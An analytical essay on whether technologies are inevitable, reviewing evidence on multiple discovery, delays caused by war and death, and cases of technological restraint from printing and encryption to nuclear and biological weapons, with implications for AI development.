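Petrov may have helped to prevent a nuclear war, which would have changed the later history of technology more than any inventor could. But he had no influence on whether anyone built the missiles. Even movable type gives Barnett and colleagues some support, since people in both China and Europe developed it. According to Lichkovski, its effects differed because casting type for thousands of Chinese characters was much harder than casting a short alphabet. This shows that an invention's effects depend on where people use it.

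Apollo and renewable energy are better evidence about development itself, because people decided to pay for work that would have happened later if left to the market. Drago adds two cases from AI. Google published the design behind modern language models, although he thinks keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He argues that these choices brought advanced AI decades closer. That timescale is a guess, and these cases, like Apollo and renewable energy, only concern when a technology arrives.

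However, the line between a technology and its use is less sharp where there are increasing returns to adoption. People who never put wheels on carts don't learn to make better axles and bearings, so how people use a technology also affects what they invent later. Arthur's engines improved only because people bought them. The Mesoamerican case is therefore stronger than it first appears, although historians disagree about why Mesoamericans didn't build wheeled carts. Many point to the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

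Lichkovski's argument has a gap, because small differences don't always accumulate. In 10,000 fair coin tosses, the share of heads will usually be within one percentage point of a half, whatever happened in the first ten. Differences accumulate when there are increasing returns, meaning that a lead attracts more users or more research, and cancel out when there aren't. To show that two histories would diverge, he needs to identify increasing returns in the technology concerned.

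Drago does propose a feedback for AI. He wants developers to build systems that help people do their jobs before others build systems that replace workers. He argues that ordinary workers will pay for such tools while they still have incomes, but that if too many lose their jobs first, the tools could become like nuclear energy, feasible but too expensive to compete. This is a plausible case of path dependence, which would make early choices important. But the two kinds of AI are less separate than steam and petrol engines were. The same language model can draft a letter for an accountant to check or do the accounts without her, so progress on one product often improves the other. Helpful tools would keep a lead only if it depended on something their rivals couldn't easily copy, such as users' habits or the laws on how companies deploy them.

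## Would someone else have made the same invention?

If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone in 1875, Elisha Gray would probably have built a working one soon afterwards. If most inventions have someone like Gray close behind, accidents and personal decisions usually change little except who the inventor is, but if few do, a lot depends on who happens to be working on what. Estimates of how often a second inventor was close behind range from 0.02% to 55%, largely because they count different things.

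### Lists of famous coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and Adams and Le Verrier both worked out Neptune's position in 1845. Sociologists call such cases multiples and call discoveries that only one person made singletons. By the early 1960s Robert Merton had collected more than 260 multiples. Barnett and colleagues quote his conclusion that multiples are the dominant pattern in science and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation."

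Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people made independently, but their list can't show how common such discoveries are, because they didn't count the ones made only once. The 148 would be nearly all the discoveries in the histories they searched if those histories contained 160, but only about one in 700 if they contained 100,000.

Ogburn and Thomas also counted discoveries as duplicates even when they were made far apart in time. They credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years later, when Archimedes was already in print. They listed Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity alongside that of three botanists who reached similar results in 1900, after biologists had overlooked Mendel for decades. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that scientists often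 ignore a new finding until somebody makes it again. A second discoverer can therefore help when the first is ignored, as well as when the first fails.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than his famous remark suggests. Historians know which scientists made a discovery, he wrote, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many people have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He worried that funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" would pay only one team per problem, and that the discovery might then become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

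The lists are good evidence that the inventions on them didn't depend on any one person. In the closest races, they also show that the invention would have come hardly any later without the winner. But we can't infer from them how much later a typical invention would have come without its inventor.

### Rates from papers and patents

To estimate how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers have to count the duplicates in a whole population of discoveries. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that do this for papers and patents. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) does it for famous inventions.

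| Study | Sample | What counted as the same discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, surveyed in 1966 | The scientist reported that somebody else had got there first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Nearly all protein structures solved from 1999 to 2017 | Separate teams independently solved the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% of proteins |
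| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | More than one paper introduced the word in the same year | 5.6% of words |
| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | Later papers repeatedly cited two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million US patents, by Clancy's estimate | The patent office had to decide who had invented first | 1,329 cases, or 0.02% |
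| Cotropia and Schwartz | 1.4 million US patents issued from 1999 to 2007 | An examiner cited the patent when rejecting a later application as not new | 14% over about ten years |
| Potter | About 190 historic inventions, 1800 to 1970 | Somebody else independently described it, seriously attempted it or made it | 55%, or 38% for successes and near-successes |

The per-project rate drawn from Hagstrom's survey is an inference. In the survey, 1.2% of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% because people were presumably halfway through their projects on average. But 63% also said it had happened at least once in their careers, and at 2.5% per project, scientists would need to have completed about 39 projects each to reach that share. If they had completed 20, the rate would be nearer 5%.

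The protein study has the best records. Biologists usually have to deposit a new structure in a shared database before they publish it, and the database keeps it confidential until then. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other. They couldn't count teams that heard about a rival and stopped early, so 2.9% is probably an underestimate of how many teams would have succeeded.

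The other figures need more correction. Painter's 5.6% includes authors who used their own new word in two papers, and Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2% or 3%. Bikard's method finds pairs only among papers with enough citations and searchable text, so dividing his pairs by all 29.3 million papers would give a meaningless rate.

The patent figures differ because one counts only inventors who claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, and the other counts claims up to a decade apart. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented first, so its patent office held hearings when two applications conflicted. Hardly any applications led to a decision in such a hearing. Examiners reject later applications far more often, but many of these rejections concern only part of a claim. In another sample, examiners objected at some point that 56% of applications were not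 new, and 32% of all applications never became patents. From this Clancy estimates that at most 57% of the objections prevented a patent, which reduces the 14% to about 8%. The 8% may still include people who had seen the earlier patent and tried to vary it, but it omits everyone who searched the records, found the patent and gave up.

Most of these methods can only detect a second discovery made within a year or two of the first, because after that everyone knows about the first. Clancy extends the estimates by asking what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea that needed a year's work. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, the idea has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years, so most ordinary papers would not be written by someone else in that time.

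### Why important ideas have more backups

The calculation assumes that all ideas are equally likely to be discovered, and this greatly affects the result. If a tenth of ideas each had a 21% chance of being discovered each year and the rest had a 1% chance, the average would still be 3%. But after 20 years, somebody would have discovered over 99% of the first group and only 18% of the second. The average would badly mislead a planner who cared mainly about the first group.

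There is good evidence that important ideas belong to the first group. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what biologists knew before starting work on it. Many more teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being discovered each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years.

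Potter's much higher rate fits this explanation. He took Wikipedia's list of inventions that had a profound and lasting effect on history and looked for other people who had worked on each one independently. He found them for 105 of about 190 inventions, and in 72 of those cases the other effort had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and it changed little between 1800 and 1970.

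The looser of his two figures includes people who had a workable idea but couldn't build it. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 for a device similar to the transistor that Bell Labs went to patent in 1948. He almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. His patent shows that the idea would have occurred to someone else, but not that the transistor could have been built earlier.

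Many attempts don't guarantee a quick success either. More than 30 people tried to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Many farmers wanted a reaper, but they waited at least 45 years for one.

Potter also had to judge whether efforts were independent. He excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, because Hancock had worked from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. He generally believed historians who called two inventors independent, so some of his multiples may depend on a single original effort. He may also have missed some independent efforts, because rivals who gave up often left no record.

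The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident or an error. Potter found no second effort for 85 of the inventions he counted, or 45%, so his count doesn't support "almost all" unless historians have lost track of a great many rivals.

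Clancy points out that the inventions least likely to have been made by someone else are those whose importance nobody recognised beforehand, since few people would have been working on them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence, because he didn't separate these inventions from ones that people already wanted.

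### What chance alone would produce

Merton thought singletons needed a special explanation, but chance may be enough. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pictured 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Each apple attracts one hand on average, though some attract several and many attract none. The number of hands on each apple approximately follows the Poisson distribution:

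P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

- P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery during some period.
- μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery in that period.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.
- k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! counts as 1.

If μ is 1, the probability that nobody makes a discovery is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability that exactly one person makes it is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. People make 63% of the possible discoveries, and about 42% of these are multiples. A historian who knew only about successful discoveries would find many multiples, even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

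| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Missed | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If this model is right, people miss few possible discoveries only when the rate of multiples is very high. Even when 69% of discoveries are multiples, people miss about one possible discovery in seven. Potter's 38% corresponds to a μ of about 0.9, which would mean that about 41% of comparable inventions went unmade in the period. The protein study's 2.9% corresponds to a μ of about 0.06.

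The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested Price's suggestion against the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in them. The lists leave out singletons and discoveries that nobody made, so the test compares the numbers of multiples with two discoverers, three, four and so on. In the model, multiples with three discoverers are μ/3 times as common as those with two. This ratio therefore gives an estimate of μ, which can be used to estimate how many discoveries people missed.

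Simonton concluded that discoveries are improbable enough that a large proportion of potential ones are never made. He also thinks that historians have overlooked many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, multiples with three discoverers look too common relative to those with two, the estimate of μ is too high, and people missed even more discoveries than the model suggests. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found most support for chance, followed by the theory that discoveries follow from the spirit of the age, and then by individual genius.

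The good fit doesn't prove that people miss so much, because no historian can count discoveries that nobody made. The model also assumes that people don't react to each other's success. Suppose instead that two teams work on every possible invention, that either team would be certain to succeed, and that in 58% of cases the slower team stops when it hears that the other has finished. Historians would again find that 42% of inventions were multiples, although people had missed nothing.

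An invention missed in one period may come in the next, so someone who believes inventions are eventually made can accept the model. The model can estimate whether an invention occurs within a period, but it can't test the order in which inventions appear or the form they take, because it treats all discoveries as interchangeable.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

To test longer delays, historians need societies that couldn't learn of each other's inventions. Barnett and colleagues claim that isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies, and their evidence is the Aztecs and the Spanish, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out streets in grids around public squares, wore dyed cotton, used money and the concept of zero, and built in stone on a large scale. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility,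 tax officials and professional soldiers.

The list is impressive, but Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities after the fact. The Aztecs had no iron, gunpowder, glass, printing press or ocean-going ships, and the Spanish had no rubber, which Mesoamericans had made into balls for about 3,000 years. How similar the two societies look also depends on how broadly we define each technology.

| Broad category, which both had | Narrower category | Who had it |
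|---|---|---|
| Metalworking | Iron tools | The Spanish |
| Money | Minted coins | The Spanish |
| Writing | An alphabet | The Spanish |
| The wheel | Wheeled carts | The Spanish |
| Intensive farming | Raised fields built in shallow lakes | The Aztecs |

The two societies match in all five cases under the broad categories and in none under the narrow ones. Both sets of categories are valid, but they test different claims. The broad matches are good evidence that large farming societies tend to need records and money and find some way to provide them, but poor evidence that societies arrive at the same machines. A fairer test would choose the categories before anyone looked at the second society.

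It would also need more than two societies. Barnett and colleagues write that both peoples developed these things independently, but zero reached Spain from India through the Arab world. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and most of Eurasia and North Africa, which is closer to one trial than to many. Barnett and colleagues also cite writing in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, but Mesopotamia and Egypt traded with each other, and scholars can't be sure that neither got the idea from the other. The Incas, by contrast, ran an empire of millions with knotted cords and no writing of the usual kind.

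The Americas provide a rare test of whether technologies appear in a fixed order. In the Near East, people smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone wrote. In Mesoamerica, people were writing by about 500 BC, at least a thousand years before they worked metal, a craft they probably learned through contact with South America. This difference isn't surprising, since writing doesn't depend on metal, but it shows that even these two major technologies had no fixed order.

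We can't learn much about dates from the comparison. Iron was common in the Near East by about 1000 BC, but no Mesoamerican society had smelted it by 1519. Historians can't say how much of that 2,500-year difference came from people's choices and how much from ores, animals or population, so they couldn't detect a delay of 50 years.

### When war or death interrupts research

Sudden breaks in research are a better test of shorter delays. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists stopped meeting colleagues from the other side at conferences. The share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. Judging by their titles, American papers before the war were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American ones. They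 then grew less similar to the enemy papers every year until the war ended. After that, the gap in topics stopped growing but didn't fully close.

If the state of knowledge determined the next discovery, scientists who started from the same knowledge should have kept working on similar things. The study is evidence that contact kept their research similar. But war also gave governments different needs, which may explain some of the divergence. Similar titles show only that people worked on related topics, so the study tests the direction of research over about four years, not whether the other side would eventually have found the same results.

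The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely apart for long enough to test whether they would make the same discoveries. Borjas and Doran studied what happened to American mathematics when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could move and publish freely. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians had done far less in these fields than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

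These cases show that able people can miss a discovery for decades after others have made it, but they don't show how often this happens. If a 2% to 3% chance each year applied to all of mathematics, most Soviet results should have been unknown in the United States, and American work should have changed dramatically when they arrived. Borjas and Doran found large effects on mathematicians' careers, but the number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to look for American equivalents of the best Soviet papers that never reached the West. Clancy suggests this, but nobody seems to have done it.

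Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how a field changes when it loses a leading scientist. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Their papers drew on different earlier literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

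Newcomers therefore replaced the lost effort quite quickly, but they didn't simply finish the dead scientist's programme. This fits Merton's view that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, though it would have taken a whole group of them. It also suggests that a single leader can influence a field's research questions for some years. The study can detect changes in direction within a few years, but it can't identify the particular discoveries the dead scientist would have made.

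War research in the United States after 1940 is an example of the opposite change, a sudden increase in effort. The government set up what became the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicine, explosives and other fields. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received more of this money with those that received less. The places that received more kept producing more patents in the same technologies until at least the 1970s, long after the contracts ended.

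Penicillin shows that an organised effort can bring an invention into use sooner. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould killed bacteria, but hardly anyone followed it up for a decade. In 1940 a team at Oxford showed that purified penicillin could cure infected mice. From 1941 the American government organised drug companies and its own laboratories to produce it in bulk, and by the Normandy landings in June 1944 they were making enough to treat the Allied wounded. Somebody would almost certainly have mass-produced penicillin without the war, but nobody can say whether peacetime companies would have needed another five years or another twenty.

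## Can a society refuse or delay a technology?

The American government brought penicillin into use sooner by funding it. It is harder to find out whether governments can also hold an invention back, because a technology that nobody built leaves little evidence. Matthijs Maas has tried to collect evidence of technological restraint, which broadly means a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build or pursue. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he uses "restraint" more narrowly, for withholding a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as a milder version.

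### About 160 candidates

Maas describes a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, including technologies that people delayed, declined to develop, or developed and then abandoned. He distinguishes between restraint that one actor chose alone, that several actors agreed on, and that an outsider imposed. He also gives what he calls subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons transfer to advanced AI. Many cases still need proper study. The list can show that restraint happens but not how often, because it leaves out the occasions when people considered restraint and went ahead anyway. The early lists of multiple discoveries likewise could not show how often such discoveries happen.

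Several of the delays the essay describes were unintended. Weavers could have used the flying shuttle for about five thousand years before it appeared in 1733, but apparently nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Political infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme.

Other cases involve a decision. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Only this second group is evidence about whether a society can refuse a technology. The flying shuttle is evidence against the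 idea that inventions arrive promptly, but no society could have refused it before someone thought of it.

Maas believes we underestimate how often restraint happens. He counts only publicly documented cases, and a government that secretly considers a weapon and drops it may leave no public record. Failures of arms control are also more memorable than weapons that never existed. Once a state has abandoned a project, people tend to assume it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable.

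Sometimes that assumption is correct, so the list may also include cases that don't belong on it. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which needed heavy shielding to protect their crews and lost much of their purpose once long-range missiles worked. He includes Project West Ford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. He also suggests that electric cars declined after 1900 because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries were then heavy and slow to charge, which is a simpler explanation for why drivers who wanted to tour bought petrol cars.

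Maas accepts that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable or too expensive. In a few cases, he finds real concern about risk, treaties, a country's reputation or public opinion. Even if three quarters of his candidates failed on cost or performance, 40 would remain, which is plenty to refute the claim that restraint never happens, though not the claim that people only give up technologies of modest value.

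AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly affect others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases its researchers have investigated.

One case is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, such as by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments, and the lack of experiments then became a reason for further opposition. Another case is human challenge trials, in which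 researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner. The ethics boards that approve medical research had little reason to allow them, because people blame a board for a trial that goes wrong but rarely for one it prevented. The third case is nuclear power.

The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the benefits would have been spread among many people. Pfizer could not have charged the world for the value of an extra month without the virus, and no single country would receive most of the gain from a cooler planet. Any one company or country therefore stood to gain much less than the trillions at stake.

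### Mechanize's rule and five of its cases

The hardest test would be a technology whose users keep most of the benefit. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent the development of such a technology will fail if it gives its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages and no substitute does nearly as well. Governments may still delay or regulate it. Besides nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues cite three failed attempts at control as support, and they attribute two apparent successes to the absence of one of these conditions.

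Printing is the oldest example of a failed attempt to restrain a technology. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used presses for their own laws and prayer books, but tried to control what other people printed through licensing and censorship. Protestantism grew anyway, though it remained very weak in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition policed both books and readers. These monarchies never tried to do without printing, so the Ottoman empire is a closer test of whether a society can refuse a technology. Jewish refugees were printing Hebrew books in Constantinople in the 1490s, but no press there published a book in Turkish until 1729, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible. Historians disagree about whether the sultans forbade it or too few readers wanted it. Either way, a large empire went without most of the benefits of printing for centuries while its rivals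 had them.

Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home failed more clearly. Until 1824 Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and until 1843 it restricted machinery exports. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States, where he rebuilt the spinning machines largely from memory. Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, conclude from the historical research that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. However, Britain was trying to keep a monopoly on machines that it used every day. Its rivals could see how profitable the machines were and had no reason to hold back.

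The same is true of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the United States classified it as a munition to restrict its export. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted calls. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case it investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. Encryption was valuable to banks and online shops, as the rule requires. It was also software, which anyone could copy in seconds and send abroad, so the controls might have failed even if the advantage had been modest.

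*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* claims that regulators find it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading, and these three cases fit that claim. Once a technology is in use, the designs exist and everyone can see what it is good for.

Nuclear power is one of the two apparent successes. Barnett and colleagues explain it by the availability of substitutes such as coal and gas, but these were worse than the explanation suggests. AI Impacts estimates that some countries lose up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by avoiding nuclear power, and that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The restraint therefore helped create the high costs that now seem to justify it. But a country that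 gave up nuclear power did not risk conquest or ruin, so the case doesn't contradict the rule.

People once called human cloning inevitable too. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. The writer Dave Karpf reviewed *Wired* magazine's coverage of the subject from the five years that followed. One contributor, Richard Seed, wrote that if he did not clone a human, someone else would. In February 2001, the magazine announced on its cover that someone would do it within 12 months. No one is known to have cloned a human.

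Karpf thinks these predictions relied on a false picture of science, in which one brave rebel makes the breakthrough. Producing Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A team trying to clone a person would have needed a laboratory, years of money and a willingness to deceive its university, and its members would have risked their careers. Companies rarely pay for such uncertain research, so a ban on public funding removed most of the support.

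Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample, but add that a country would wait decades, if not centuries, for any competitive benefit from it. That is reasonable, since a cloned genius would still need twenty years to grow up. Their reply also exposes a weakness in the rule, which sets no thresholds for "quick", "overwhelming" or "irreplaceable". A defender can therefore explain any successful restraint by saying that the advantage was too slow or too small. A fair test would require someone to rate a technology's advantages before knowing whether people had adopted it.

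### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions about as well as anything in history. Barnett and colleagues consider them the true test, and note that many countries developed and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent this. Whether the number of countries counts as "many" depends on what people expected at the time. In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) gives an upper figure of 25.

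| Year | Kennedy's warning | Actual number of nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | – | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India after its test of 1974 |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

Kennedy was explaining why he kept seeking a ban on nuclear tests by describing what might happen "unless we are successful", so he may have chosen alarming numbers. Still, the outcome was far better than he feared. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Only ten states have built a bomb of their own, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. At least 21 of the programmes therefore never produced a bomb.

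The rule holds for humanity as a whole, because somebody built the bomb and nobody has managed to abolish it, but it fails for individual states in most cases. A defender of the rule could reply that West Germany and Japan had a substitute, since the United States had promised to protect them with its own weapons. That is a large part of the explanation, but one government chose to make that promise, partly to stop its allies from building bombs. Inspections under a treaty that came into force in 1970 also helped. So did the physics of making bomb material, which requires large, expensive plants that are fairly easy to find.

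The great powers also discussed giving up the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have handed over its weapons to an international authority, but only after the authority had control of everyone else's nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this episode. Some stress that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also emphasise how unusual it was for influential people to seriously consider giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made, and such openings seem to be brief.

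The ban on biological weapons shows that a country can secretly break an agreement that lacks routine inspections. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what appeared to be a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

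Mechanize's rule can explain the American decision, but not why the Soviet Union made the opposite one. Germs are slow and unreliable weapons that can infect the army that releases them. Both countries faced these drawbacks and had nuclear weapons as a substitute, so something else must have made the difference. Secrecy was one factor, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating.

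States sometimes restrain themselves without inspectors to check on them. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, notes that states have refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. In the Second World War, for example, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them in battle, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. But they limited only their use of gas, and both sides kept making it.

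| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored printing in Catholic Europe | Large | Handwritten copies | Hard: small shops, smuggled books | Centuries | Printing spread, but censors limited its use in some countries |
| Machinery exports from Britain | Large for the buyers | Hand work, local machines | Hard: skilled workers could slip away | Until 1843 | Industry spread abroad |
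| Strong encryption | Large for online business | Weaker encryption | Very hard: anyone could copy it | About five years | The controls collapsed |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, dams | Easy | Decades, in some countries | Fewer plants, and costly ones |
| Human cloning | Small or distant | Other fertility treatments | Moderate | Since 1997 | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons, for states without them | Very large | An ally's protection | Fairly easy | Since 1970 | Nine nuclear powers |
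| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and ordinary weapons | Very hard | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union cheated until the early 1990s |

The size of the advantage doesn't separate the failures from the successes very well, because nuclear weapons offered the largest advantage and spread slowly. The ease of checking compliance separates them at least as well. Restraint held best where a violator needed a large plant or a well-equipped laboratory, and worst where a person could carry the technology across a border in a suitcase or in his head. But seven cases can't settle which factor matters more, especially since Barnett and colleagues chose six of them when arguing for their own rule.

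### Forgetting how to build a bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could, in one important sense, uninvent the bomb, though it is often said that nobody can. Designers rely partly on tacit knowledge, the kind of unwritten skill that Dan Wang calls process knowledge. This skill survives only if practitioners teach it to successors, even though textbooks preserve the physics of a bomb. They thought that if design stopped for about two generations, the skill might vanish, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

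Mackenzie and Spinardi begin their evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

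Copying the bomb also took a long time. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Missing skill only partly explains these delays, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

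MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their work still required human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

An American experiment of the 1960s suggests that the skill is less essential. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But nobody built it, so the experiment did not test whether outsiders could cast the metal and shape the explosives.

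In MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the later book version of the argument, the two sociologists give three reasons not to exaggerate it. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would already know that it was possible and roughly how hard it was. Some of the skill could come from nuclear power stations or other military work. And there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb, as South Africa partly showed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats lost skill as one part of a larger process in which a state also dismantles the materials, institutions and habits of thought that support its weapons.

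A long ban on a weapon could become easier to enforce as the people who know how to build it retire. Even if others could relearn the skills, doing so would slow down a state that broke the agreement. Inspectors who came once a year might miss a state that could rebuild its weapons in three months, but they would have about three chances to notice one that needed three years. The loss of skills would help less with a ban on software, since anyone who has a copy can run it.

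### When a delay is long enough to matter

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a transformative technology but deny that they can do without it. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu see no compelling reason to think that regulation would delay AI long enough to keep economic growth at its historical rate for several decades. But a safety planner may not need a delay that long. If a vaccine will take eight years to develop, the planner needs to delay the weapon it protects against by at least eight years.

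A delay can also be useful because it gives people time to learn about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Further development is risky because it can't be reversed, but waiting postpones benefits that people want soon. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

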